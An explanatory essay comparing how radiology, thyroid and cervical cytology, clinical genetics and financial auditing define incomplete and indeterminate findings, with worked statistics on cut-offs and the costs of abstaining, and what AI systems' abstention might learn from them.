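# How professions report indeterminate findings and what AI abstention can learn

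## What is an indeterminate finding, and how does it differ from a refusal?

An indeterminate finding is the result of a completed examination that leaves the question open. Radiologists, pathologists, geneticists, forensic examiners and auditors have standard categories for such results, with written conditions for using them and often a specified next step. AI systems mostly either answer a question or decline it, and no standards body appears to have published comparable categories for them. Whether AI systems would benefit from such categories depends first on the kind of non-answer, because people use the same few words ("inconclusive", "indeterminate", "I can't tell you that") for situations with little in common.

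Suppose a woman has a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, at a clinic she hasn't visited before. The radiologist sees a patch of denser tissue that may have been there for ten years or may have appeared since last spring, but her earlier images are at another hospital. US regulations allow the radiologist to report the result as "Incomplete: Need prior mammograms for comparison" (category 0 in BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting system). The rule, which FDA's *MQSA Alternative Standard #25* (2024) reproduces, reserves this phrase for examinations where the radiologist should compare the images before making a final assessment. The radiologist must then issue a second report within 30 calendar days, whether or not the earlier images arrive.

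A patient's earlier mammograms are worth obtaining because they reduce false alarms. Of the six studies of recall rates in the review *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists' observer performance?*, five found that radiologists who had the earlier images called fewer women back for further tests. The average recall rate was 26.6% with earlier images and 37.9% without. Having the earlier images did not help radiologists find more cancers.

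The second woman's file is complete because the radiologist has taken the extra views and compared them with the old ones. A focal asymmetry remains, which is a small area of tissue with no match in the other breast. It is almost certainly harmless, but the radiologist cannot confirm that from the images. *BI-RADS 3*, a review of the "probably benign" category, lists focal asymmetry as one of the few findings that belong there, and only after a complete diagnostic evaluation. The woman avoids a biopsy for now and comes back for another image in some months.

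A "probably benign" finding is indeterminate in the plain sense of the word, because the examination is over and the images cannot rule out a small chance of cancer. Radiologists might still object to the word. *How to improve your breast cancer program*, a guide to the same reporting system, puts the risk of cancer in this category below 2% and warns against using it as an "indeterminate malignancy category" or as a substitute for a proper work-up. The warning is about putting hard cases in the category to avoid resolving them.

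### Incomplete, indeterminate, withheld

The first woman's finding is incomplete because something obtainable is missing. The second woman's finding is indeterminate. If a third woman phones the clinic, the receptionist may have her report open on the screen but not be allowed to read results over the phone. That is a refusal, because a policy forbids the answer regardless of what anyone knows.

These cases differ in what would change the outcome. A set of old images would change it for the first woman, time or a different kind of test for the second, and permission for the third. An indeterminate finding also usually provides evidence, sometimes a good deal of it, but the refusal provides none about the caller's health, since the receptionist would use the same words for a clean scan and for a tumour.

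AI research often groups indeterminate findings and refusals under one term. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and gives three grounds for it: the question may be unanswerable as put, the model may lack confidence, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. In the survey's formal version, each ground gets a score between 0 and 1, and the system abstains fully if any score is zero. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to answer, but it doesn't tell the person asking why the system declined. Anyone who later counts the non-answers may also mistake a policy refusal for a lack of knowledge. It is clearer to use "abstention" for declining because of what is not known and "refusal" for declining because of a rule.

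Medicine had sorted out much of the not-knowing side by 1987. Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987), in *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, complained that researchers either dropped patients whose results were neither positive nor negative or forced them into the wrong box, and proposed widening the usual four-cell table of results to six cells. Their three types depend on the likelihood ratio, which is how often a result occurs in people who have the disease divided by how often it occurs in people who do not:

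- An uninterpretable result comes from a test that fell below the minimum standard for an adequate one, such as a contaminated urine culture.
- An intermediate result has a likelihood ratio above that of a negative result and below that of a positive one.
- An indeterminate result has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so that the doctor knows as much after the test as before it.

Simel's "indeterminate" is therefore much narrower than the everyday word, which also covers intermediate results. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, made a distinction that fits the two mammograms better, calling uninterpretable results invalid and intermediate and indeterminate results valid. Repeating a contaminated culture may well produce an answer, whereas a valid but inconclusive test should give the same result again, apart from measurement error and changes in the patient.

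The distinction is not completely clear. Shinkins and colleagues cite a study of heart ultrasound in which heavy calcification of the valve made images unreadable, so the failure to get a readable image was a clue about the valve. Anyone who files a case as incomplete should therefore record why.

### The basic statistics, and what a second cut-off does

The usual measures of a test are all calculated from one table. The counts below are invented. A test estimates each of 1,000 patients' chance of having a disease, and a later, definitive examination establishes who has it.

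| Chance the test assigns | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| 10% | 22 | 198 | 220 |
| 2% | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 20%. Suppose the clinic uses a single cut-off at 50% and calls everyone above it positive. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the test calls positive, here 138 of 200, or 69%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative, here 758 of 800, or 95%. A patient who has a result wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is its predictive value. Of the 180 people with a positive result, 138 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 77%. Of the 820 with a negative result, 758 are healthy, so the negative predictive value is 92%.

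The likelihood ratio of a positive result is about 13, because 69% of ill patients and 5.25% of healthy ones test positive. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this number gives the odds afterwards. At 20% prevalence, a positive result raises the odds from 1:4 to a little over 3:1, which is the 77% again. In a population where only 2% are ill, the same result would mean about a 21% chance of disease. So a predictive value from one clinic can be badly wrong at another where the disease is rarer or more common.

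Calibration is about the first column. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) explains it with a definition credited to the statistician Dawid, that it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The invented test is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients in the 30% row are ill and the other rows match their percentages too. It still makes 104 mistakes at the single cut-off, so calibration does not make a test sharp.

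If two cut-offs, at 25% and 75%, replace the single one, patients above 75% get a positive result and patients below 25% get a negative one. The 180 patients in the 60% and 30% rows form a middle category that gets neither. False positives fall from 42 to 10, and missed cases fall from 62 to 32. Coverage, the share of all patients who get a definite answer, drops from 100% to 82%. Selective accuracy, which is accuracy among only those patients, rises from 90% to 95%. However, 118 of the 180 patients in the middle category would have had a correct answer under the old rule.

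Moving the lower cut-off down to 5% widens the middle category. Missed cases fall again, to 10, and coverage falls to 60%. But a result in a middle category this wide tells the patient almost nothing. When the category was narrower, 43% of the patients in it were ill, more than twice the prevalence of 20%. Now it holds 400 people, of whom 100, or 25%, are ill. The likelihood ratio has fallen from about 3 to 1.3, close to Simel's "indeterminate".

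Shinkins and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart failure in breathless patients. A result below 167 nanograms per litre counts as no heart failure, above 462 as heart failure, and anything between as inconclusive. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* sorts written scan reports by how certain the radiologist seems to be of appendicitis, with under 10% as negative, over 90% as positive, and anything from 10% to 90% as indeterminate.

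Shinkins and colleagues also rework a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, using a table of 747 patients. The scans gave a definite result for 85% of them, and 99% of those results were right. When the 111 inconclusive scans are counted, only 84% of patients got a correct definite answer, so selective accuracy is close to meaningless without coverage. Ten of the 111 patients with inconclusive scans had cancer, about 9%, compared with 20% of all the patients. An inconclusive scan therefore indicated a somewhat lower than average chance of cancer, which a report saying only "we couldn't tell" would have hidden.

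### When abstaining pays

Where the cut-offs should go depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − L(1 − p).

The expected score from answering is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. Most examinations and AI benchmarks set L at 0, which makes the threshold zero, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

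For the invented test, L = 3 gives the cut-offs already used. A positive answer needs a chance of disease above 75%, and a negative answer needs a chance of health above 75%, which means a chance of disease below 25%. Answering every case earns 896 − 3 × 104 = 584 points. Abstaining on the middle 180 earns 778 − 3 × 42 = 652. Abstaining on the 10% row as well would reduce the score to 520, so abstaining too often also lowers the score.

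This is a form of Chow's reject rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). Chow had worked on the problem since the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters. As stated in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970), the rule chooses the most probable class but rejects the case if that class's probability is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Raising the threshold increases rejections and reduces errors.

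*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) expresses the costs as a ratio: the cost of abstaining minus the cost of being right, divided by the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being right. With the point values above, counting points earned as negative costs, the ratio is 1/(1 + L). This is the largest chance of error worth accepting, so the smallest acceptable chance of being right is L/(1 + L).

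On a yes-or-no question, the likelier answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining gains nothing unless L is above 1. The two kinds of mistake can also carry different penalties. If a false alarm loses 3 points but a missed disease loses 19, a negative answer needs 95% confidence and the lower cut-off moves to 5%. The wide middle category that looked uninformative earlier is then the right one.

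Kalai and colleagues apply the same rule to language models, but start with the threshold. They would choose a confidence level t, state it in the test question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but their formula gives 3.) In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) set the penalty at 4, which makes the threshold 80%, and applied it to three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. Their employer sells one of the three. When the systems answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time, so selective accuracy hardly separated them. Their abstention rates ranged from 0.2% to 11.1%. Google's system, which almost never abstained, had the highest plain accuracy, but OpenAI's ranked first once errors were penalized. Nobody had told the systems about the penalty, so the scores reflect their default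 behavior, not how well they can follow such a rule.

This reasoning assumes that p is correct. Suppose the invented test were overconfident and assigned 80% to the patients in its 60% row. Following the rule would then mean answering those 80 cases, getting 48 right and 32 wrong, and losing a net 48 points that abstaining would have saved.

### Close calls and unfamiliar cases

A well-calibrated p can also fail when a case is unlike any used in the calibration. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two grounds for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection is for cases where the candidate answers are too close to call. The test can't distinguish the 48 ill patients in the 60% row from the 32 healthy ones, and data on ten thousand more such patients would make the 60% more precise without separating the two groups. Ambiguity can also arise when a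 model is too simple to capture the true pattern. Novelty rejection is for cases that differ from everything in the training data: a rare condition, a broken sensor, an input someone built to deceive the model, or a population that has changed since training.

Chow's rule catches close calls but can completely miss cases unlike the training examples. Many classifiers learn only where the border between two classes runs, and their confidence grows with distance from it. A bizarre case may be far from the border just because it is far from all the training examples, and the classifier will then give it a confident answer. Catching such a case requires measuring how similar it is to the training examples. Hendrickx and colleagues describe designs that put a filter of this kind in front of the classifier. Because the filter doesn't use the classifier's output, it does little to catch close calls,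 so a system that must handle both kinds of case needs both checks.

The remedies also differ. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that overlap between classes can mean the data are missing a feature, in which case it is useful to obtain it. The first woman's old mammograms are such a feature. When a case is unlike anything in the training data, more measurements of the same kind may not help, and it makes sense to pass the case to someone who has seen others like it.

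## How do professions define their incomplete and indeterminate categories?

Professional reporting systems attach the remedy to the label. When a radiologist reports "probably benign", the referring doctor knows without asking that the woman should come back in about six months and that her chance of cancer is at most 2%. Radiologists, pathologists, geneticists and auditors built their systems separately, but the same parts keep turning up in them:

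- a reason, meaning the kind of gap that prevented a definite answer
- an entry rule, meaning the written conditions a case must meet
- a risk range, meaning the share of cases in the category that should turn out positive
- a next step
- an audit, in which someone later counts how often staff used the category and how its cases turned out

None of the four professions publishes this list in this form. It is meant for comparing their systems, some of which don't cover every item.

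### Breast imaging

BI-RADS has seven categories, numbered 0 to 6. Categories 1 and 2 are for normal and benign results, 5 is for findings that are almost certainly cancer, and 6 is for cancer that a biopsy has proved. Uncertain results go into categories 0, 3 or 4.

Category 0 is for examinations that the radiologist cannot finish interpreting. According to ACR's *FDA Responses to Questions*, US clinics could use a single phrase for these from 2003, "additional imaging evaluation and/or prior mammograms for comparison". The "and/or" did not specify whether the patient had to return for more X-rays or the clinic had to request earlier mammograms from another hospital. Amended US regulations replaced the phrase with two separate ones in September 2024. The 2025 BI-RADS manual also separates "Need Additional Imaging Evaluation" from "Need Prior Imaging for Comparison", and ACR (2025) extends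 this split to every type of breast imaging.

The 30-day limit applies only when a clinic is waiting for old mammograms; the regulations set no limit when the patient needs more images. Under the first version of the rule, the second report had to give a final assessment, from "negative" to "highly suggestive of malignancy", even if the radiologist saw from the old images that a dense patch was new and wanted extra views before deciding. ACR (2024) reported that FDA approved an alternative standard in October 2024. It allows the second report to be "need additional imaging evaluation", so a case can now move from one incomplete category to the other.

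Radiologists are not supposed to keep a case in category 0 just because another test might help. ACR's *Mammography FAQ* (2024) gives the example of a radiologist who would like an MRI after a woman's extra X-rays and ultrasound are done. The radiologist should give a final assessment first and put the MRI in the recommendations, so the report still stands if the woman never has the scan.

Guides to the new BI-RADS manual disagree about how to categorize findings that already look like cancer. Schijf and Smithuis, in *BI-RADS v2025 Manual*, put them in category 0 at screening because the woman has not yet had a full work-up. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, would assign category 4 or 5 immediately. They also leave temporary category 0 results out of the audit, whereas the ACR requires the original screening result to remain category 0 for audit purposes. The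 ACR's rule fits better with the manual's definition of a positive screening examination as one that leads to additional images. If category 0 results were left out, a clinic could recall half its patients without the audit showing it.

The warning against putting hard cases, such as a puzzling shadow, in category 3, "probably benign", reflects the lack of studies showing that such cases are rarely cancer. For the findings that do belong there, *Inappropriate Use of BI-RADS Category 3* recounts how five major studies between 1987 and 2001 helped establish that at most 2% are cancer.

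After a complete work-up, a radiologist may use category 3 only for a short list of appearances: a solid mass with a sharp outline and no calcium in it, a single group of small round calcium deposits, or a focal asymmetry with no suspicious features. *BI-RADS 3*, the review of this category, adds that if other tissue hides part of a mass's edge, at least 75% of the edge must be visible and sharp, and no visible part may look suspicious. It also excludes any asymmetry that is new or has grown since the last mammogram, because more than 12% of those found at screening are cancer.

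*BI-RADS 3* describes a study of screening ultrasound by Chae and colleagues that shows how much the written conditions matter. Radiologists had put 14.6% of the examinations in category 3. When the researchers reread the images using explicit criteria, they reclassified 225 patients, 213 as benign and 12 as suspicious. Most of the errors were therefore overcautious, and an error of this kind puts a healthy woman through up to two years of repeat examinations.

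The next step is imaging at 6, 12 and 24 months. A finding that shrinks or disappears can move to a benign category, and one that grows or changes for the worse goes to biopsy. If a woman would rather have the biopsy straight away, Schijf and Smithuis advise leaving the finding in category 3 and noting that the patient or her doctor requested the biopsy. This keeps the category as a record of the evidence. If radiologists moved the finding up to "suspicious" to justify the procedure, nobody could later use the category to check the 2% figure.

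The ACR lists the outcomes of category 3 cases as a new part of the BI-RADS manual's basic audit, which did not include them until 2025. Stamatia Destounis, who chairs the ACR's Breast Imaging Commission, expects some surprises. In an interview by Hall (2026), *Stamatia Destounis, MD, FACR, Discusses Key Changes for the Updated BI-RADS System*, she described radiologists who find "their BI-RADS 3 bucket running 20 percent or 30 percent". She seems to mean the share of their cases, since she added that the category should be a very small part of a practice.

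Category 4, "suspicious", covers nearly all the rest of the scale. A woman in it may have a 3% chance of cancer or a 90% chance. American Cancer Society's *Understanding Your Mammogram Report* gives the usual subdivisions:

| Subdivision | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| 4A, low suspicion | more than 2%, up to 10% |
| 4B, moderate suspicion | more than 10%, up to 50% |
| 4C, high suspicion | more than 50%, below 95% |

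The next step for all three subdivisions is a biopsy. US clinics may add the subdivision to a mammogram report but must still include the word "Suspicious". The subdivision also helps the doctor interpret the biopsy result. A benign result is plausible in 4A, but in 4C, where cancer was the more likely explanation, the doctor should consider whether the needle missed the abnormality.

The 2025 manual extends the subdivisions to breast MRI. In three studies that Minichetti and colleagues cite, 2.5% to 14.2% of 4A findings were cancer, compared with 21.4% to 41.2% of 4B and 77.2% to 83.3% of 4C. The rates rise from 4A to 4C as intended and mostly fall within the categories' ranges, although the highest 4A rate exceeds that category's 10% limit.

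### Thyroid and cervical cells

Pathologists use the Bethesda system to classify cells from a thyroid nodule, a lump in the gland at the front of the neck. A doctor draws the cells out through a fine needle, so the sample is small and sometimes useless. *The 2023 Bethesda System for Reporting Thyroid Cytopathology* (2023) has six categories: nondiagnostic, benign, atypia of undetermined significance, follicular neoplasm, suspicious for malignancy, and malignant. It gives each category a single name, whereas earlier editions allowed alternatives for some.

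The incomplete category, "nondiagnostic", depends on a cell count. An adequate sample normally needs at least six groups of thyroid follicular cells, with at least ten cells in each. The most important exception is that a sample with any worrying cells can't be classed as nondiagnostic, however few cells it has. Pathologists also report the reason a sample was nondiagnostic, such as blood covering the cells, a drying artefact, or a needle that drew only cyst fluid. According to Radiopaedia's *Bethesda system for reporting thyroid cytopathology*, the usual next step is a repeat sample under ultrasound guidance, which produces a diagnosis about 70% of the time.

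The reported risk of cancer after a nondiagnostic sample is about 13%, with a range of 5% to 20%, compared with about 4% after a benign one. The true risk for everyone with a nondiagnostic sample is probably lower. The Bethesda percentages come mainly from nodules that surgeons removed, because only then can a pathologist examine the whole nodule. Surgeons don't remove many nodules after a nondiagnostic sample, and those they do remove tend to have other worrying features.

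Atypia of undetermined significance, or AUS, is the indeterminate category in the strict sense. The pathologist has enough cells, and some look abnormal, but not abnormal enough for "follicular neoplasm" or "suspicious for malignancy". The 2023 edition gives an average cancer risk of 22%, with an expected range of 13% to 30%. The doctor and patient can then choose a repeat sample, a genetic test on the cells, continued observation or surgery to remove half the gland, so the next step is much less definite than the repeat mammogram in six months.

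The Bethesda system also recommends a cap on AUS, while BI-RADS has no cap for category 3. The first edition recommended that laboratories use AUS for no more than 7% of samples, and the second raised this to 10%. Laboratories' AUS rates vary a lot. Merino, Hernández and colleagues found that AUS made up 7.5% of thyroid samples at one hospital between 2014 and 2022. Bagıs, Can and colleagues (2024) counted 1,224 AUS results among 6,940 samples, or 17.6%, and noted that pathologists often disagree about which samples count as AUS.

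A high rate also changes what the category means. Suppose a laboratory has 100 AUS samples a year and 22 are cancers. If its pathologists become more cautious and add 100 samples that they would previously have called benign, of which 4 are cancers, the risk in the category falls from 22% to 13%. A patient relying on the published 22% would then overestimate their risk. Empendium's *Diagnostic categories in cytology of the thyroid gland* states in a table note that the risk in each category differs between institutions.

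The 2023 edition divides AUS into two subgroups because abnormal cell nuclei are more worrying than other kinds of atypia, such as an unusual arrangement of the cells. Reports now specify which kind the pathologist saw, so they give a more specific reason for the indeterminate result and a more specific estimate of the risk of cancer.

Cervical screening has a separate Bethesda system with a similar category, atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance, or ASC-US. Squamous cells line the outer part of the cervix. A pathologist uses ASC-US when some of these cells suggest a precancerous change but are too few, or too mildly abnormal, for a definite interpretation. If a slide has too few readable cells, the pathologist reports it as "unsatisfactory" and the woman returns for another sample.

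ASC-US has an unusually good follow-up test, which splits this vague category into two groups with clear and different next steps. The laboratory tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. It can often use what is left of the same sample, so the woman may not need another visit. Under the 2019 US guidelines, a woman should have a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix through a magnifying instrument, if her immediate risk of severe precancer or cancer is at least 4%. With ASC-US and a positive HPV test, her risk is just above that threshold, unless earlier screening suggests a lower risk. With a negative test, her risk is far below it, and she comes back in three years.

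Laboratories also audit their use of ASC-US without waiting years to see who develops cancer. They compare the number of atypical results with the number of definite precancerous ones. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio above about 3 to 1 is a warning of overuse. They can also check what share of ASC-US samples test positive for HPV. If the share is unusually low, the pathologists are probably putting harmless changes in the category.

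### Genetic variants

A genetic test compares a patient's DNA with a reference sequence and lists the differences, which geneticists call variants. The laboratory then classifies each relevant variant as pathogenic (able to cause disease), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. A variant is of uncertain significance (a VUS) if the evidence doesn't meet the criteria for either the pathogenic categories or the benign categories, or if it meets some of the criteria for both.

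In genetics, the "uncertain significance" category covers a wide range of probabilities, from 10% to 90%, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG). The "likely" categories on either side should mean 90% to 99% confidence (Bennett, 2024).

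A laboratory can calculate such a number with a points scale that Tavtigian and colleagues published in 2020. Each piece of evidence adds points if it suggests disease and subtracts them if it suggests the variant is harmless. The calculation starts at a 10% probability that the variant causes disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and each point multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio of about 2.08. Five points multiply the odds by about 39, which brings them to 4.3 to 1, or 81%, and the variant is still a VUS. A sixth point raises the probability to 90%, which makes the variant likely pathogenic. A total of −1 lowers it to about 5%, which makes the variant likely benign.

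However, a variant can have zero points either because nobody has studied it or because strong evidence on both sides cancels out. In the language of mammography, the first is incomplete and the second indeterminate, and the probability alone does not distinguish them. The difference matters for patients whose ancestry is poorly represented in genetic databases. Mighton and colleagues point out that these patients get more VUS results because laboratories have less data from people like them. Their uncertainty is largely due to a lack of evidence that someone could collect.

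ACMG's working group recommends dividing variants of uncertain significance (VUS) into VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high and using these terms on reports. Doctors could then concentrate on the variants most likely to matter, and laboratories could move VUS-low variants to a supplement or, for some tests, leave them out. Several laboratories already use similar subdivisions, each with its own definitions. The revised classification standards (SVC v4.0), from ACMG and three partner organizations, are due to include shared definitions.

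In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues tested a draft of the standards. They gave experienced laboratories 30 variants along with the evidence on each, so that differences in the evidence participants could find would not affect the result. Each variant received 26 classifications on average. With only three levels (pathogenic side, uncertain, benign side), at least 90% of the classifications agreed for 28 of the 30 variants. With all seven levels, including three kinds of variant of uncertain significance (VUS), agreement fell below 80% for four variants. Agreement was lowest for a deletion that the organizers expected participants to call likely pathogenic. Sixteen did, nine chose VUS-high and one chose VUS-mid.

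The pilot also found disagreement about variants that barely qualified as "likely benign." For four variants, more than 20% of participants disagreed with the classification that the rules produced. Three of these had been classified as "likely benign" on a single negative point, and for two of those three, 42% of participants disagreed with the result even though they had applied the entry rule correctly.

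Mighton and colleagues still called the revised standards upcoming in April 2026, and a third phase of the pilot was due to begin that March. The American Society of Nephrology's *ACMG AMP Variant Classification Standards Cheat Sheet* gives late 2026 as the expected date. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a data format for exchanging the new classifications, is marked as a draft that may change significantly. Until the standards appear, laboratories may use "VUS-high" to mean different things.

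The rules for reporting a VUS depend on why the patient was tested. ACMG's working group would report one to a patient whose symptoms fit the gene, but generally not to a healthy person being screened. The difference again reflects prevalence, since a VUS in a heart gene is much more likely to matter in someone with heart disease. The working group surveyed 828 people, mostly clinicians and laboratory staff, and most supported nearly all of its recommendations. The 36 respondents from patient groups generally wanted laboratories to report VUS in more situations. They were highly engaged and perhaps not typical, but they were the only group in the survey whose own results were at stake.

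The working group asks laboratories to name the specific evidence that would change a variant's classification. For example, if testing the parents shows that a variant is new in the child, that counts as evidence that the variant is the cause. Testing relatives with and without the disease can also provide evidence, as can laboratory experiments on what the variant does. Laboratories should update their reports when a classification changes, most urgently when a variant leaves the pathogenic or benign side altogether. They should also track how many variants in each subclass are later reclassified, and in which direction. This tracking would amount to an audit, but so far it is only a recommendation.

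### Company accounts

An auditor's report gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are fairly presented. Most opinions are "unmodified", or clean. International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers the rest. The type of opinion depends on whether the auditor found a material misstatement or could not get enough evidence to tell whether there is one, and on whether the effect, or possible effect, is limited or "pervasive". A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough that it could influence people who rely on the accounts.

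| | Material but limited | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond specific items in the accounts, if it is confined to a few items that make up a substantial part of them, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need in order to understand the accounts at all. The standard sets no percentage threshold and leaves the decision to the auditor's judgment.

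Suppose a company hires its auditor in February, too late to watch the stock count on December 31. If the stock is a modest share of the company's assets and no other procedure can establish how much there was, the auditor issues a qualified opinion that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the stock figure. If the auditor did see the stock and the company has overvalued it, the opinion is also qualified, but the wording is "except for the effects". An investor can tell from the word "possible" whether the auditor found something wrong or could not look. If a fire destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor disclaims an opinion. If the accounts are misleading throughout because the company left out a major subsidiary, the opinion is adverse.

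Several rules in ISA 705 make it hard to use a disclaimer as an escape. An auditor who can't carry out one procedure must try others, and if those provide enough evidence, the audit's scope doesn't count as limited. If managers block the work, the auditor must ask them to stop, then tell the people who oversee the company, and may have to resign where the law allows. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must still describe any misstatement already found. A report that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them, because readers might rely on it too much.

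Auditors treat uncertainty about the future differently. If a company faces a lawsuit that could go either way and its accounts describe the risk properly, the auditor can usually give a clean opinion, perhaps with a paragraph drawing attention to the case, because the auditor has all the evidence there is. In extremely rare cases, where several uncertainties could interact, the standard calls for a disclaimer even though the auditor has enough evidence on each.

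ISA 705 therefore defines its reasons more carefully than the other three systems but gives no risk range. Nobody publishes the share of disclaimed accounts that turned out to be wrong, and many of those accounts can't be checked because the records are gone. Regulators and audit firms inspect samples of past audits, but they check whether the evidence justified the opinion and have no independent result, such as a biopsy, to compare it with.

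### "Cannot exclude" and the formal categories

The table compares the categories that professions use when evidence is missing or inconclusive. The last row covers a phrase that doctors often write in ordinary reports.

| Category | Reason | Entry rule | Risk range | Next step | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS 0 | More images or earlier images needed | Mainly for screening | None | Obtain them; 30-day limit when waiting for earlier mammograms | Screening recalls |
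| BI-RADS 3 | Known type of finding, very probably harmless | Full work-up and a listed appearance | Above 0%, up to 2% | Images at 6, 12 and 24 months | Outcomes, new in 2025 |
| Thyroid, nondiagnostic | Inadequate sample | Too few cells, none atypical | About 13% (5–20%) | Repeat the sample | Rate of use |
| Thyroid, AUS | Mild atypia | Falls short of the more serious categories | About 22% (13–30%) | Repeat, genetic test, observation or surgery | Recommended cap of 10% |
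| Cervical, ASC-US | Possible precancerous change | Too slight or too few cells to be definite | Depends on the HPV result | HPV test | Ratio to definite results; share HPV-positive |
| Genetic VUS | Too little or conflicting evidence | Criteria not met on either side | 10–90% | Family or laboratory studies | Tracking recommended |
| Audit disclaimer | Not enough evidence | Possible effect material and pervasive | None | Explain the basis; resign in some cases | Inspection of files |
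| "Cannot exclude" | Whatever the writer had in mind | None | None | Only if the writer adds one | None |

"Cannot exclude malignancy" is nearly always true, so a radiologist could write it about a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and about a blurred image or a clear one. Two doctors can read it differently, and nobody can count how often it was right, because it makes no specific claim. Categories with formal names can be imprecise too. In genetics, "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS) covers as wide a range of probabilities as "indeterminate" does in the study of appendicitis scans.

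The phrase "cannot exclude" can guide care when it is part of a defined category, but in a free-text report a doctor would have to guess what to do with it. Cervical pathologists have an official category called "atypical squamous cells, cannot exclude" a high-grade lesion, or ASC-H. It is separate from ASC-US because the risk is higher, and a woman who gets this result normally goes straight to colposcopy.

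US mammography regulations leave the least room for interpretation. Every report must contain one of the approved assessment phrases, and a category number alone is not enough. The ACR publishes a table of the few equivalents that regulators accept, such as "Probably Benign Finding" for "Probably Benign", and any other wording of the assessment breaks the rules. Radiologists can still describe what they saw in their own words, but they must also choose a category.

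## What happens after a patient gets an indeterminate result?

Most patients with an indeterminate result turn out not to have the disease, and a large share miss at least some of the recommended follow-up. The evidence is best for mammograms, where a national registry has followed tens of thousands of women, and for borderline cervical smears, where a randomized trial compared three ways to proceed. It is weaker for thyroid nodules, because usually only an operation settles the diagnosis. Genetic variants are even harder to study, because a result can stay uncertain for years.

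### Probably benign breast findings

In *Cancer Yield and Patterns of Follow-up for BI-RADS Category 3*, Berg, Berg and colleagues (2020) traced women whom radiologists had recalled after a screening mammogram and then put in category 3, "probably benign". They used records from January 2009 to March 2018 from 471 clinics in the National Mammography Database, which covers clinics across the US. They counted only each woman's first category 3 finding and excluded women who had already had breast cancer.

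Of the 45,202 women, 1,574 had a biopsy straight away, and 72 of those had cancer. The other 43,628 accepted surveillance. Over the next two years, 4,894 of them (11.2%) had a biopsy and 810 (1.86%) turned out to have cancer. According to RSNA's *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020), radiologists downgraded another 35,325 (81.0%) to a normal or benign result, leaving 3,409 under surveillance. Including the 72 cancers found by immediate biopsy, 1.95% of the whole group had cancer, just inside the category's 2% limit.

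AuntMinnie's *6-month follow-up effective for BI-RADS 3 mammo findings* (2020) gives the results for each visit as percentages of the women who attended it.

| Visit | Women seen | Had a biopsy | Had cancer | Downgraded to normal or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days | 922 | 8.4% | 1.3% | 18.3% |
| 6 months | 31,465 | 9.5% | 1.5% | 45.7% |
| 12 months | 18,748 | 6.5% | 1.2% | 63.5% |
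| 24 months | 7,352 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 83.2% |

Only 72.5% of the women due at six months came, and only 72.1% of the 25,997 due at 12 months did. After the 12-month visit, 12,881 women, or 29.5% of those who started, were still under surveillance, and more than half of them had missed that visit.

Radiologists had been arguing about whether the first follow-up could wait a year, since some earlier studies had found very few cancers in category 3. Berg and colleagues found 468 of the 810 cancers (57.8%) at or before the six-month visit and concluded that women do need to come back then. But six months was the first scheduled visit, and on a yearly schedule radiologists would presumably have found most of the same cancers at 12 months. The finding therefore doesn't settle the more important question of whether the extra wait would have done harm.

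There are some signs that it could. About a third of the cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue. But among the invasive cancers that doctors diagnosed within six months and checked for spread, 12% had reached the lymph nodes. The cancer rate in category 3 was also well above the 0.54% that the researchers found within a year in women whose findings radiologists had downgraded, so the women under surveillance were at higher risk. A registry can show that the six-month visit finds cancers, but nobody assigned women to a yearly schedule for comparison, so it would take a trial to measure how much the earlier visit helps them.

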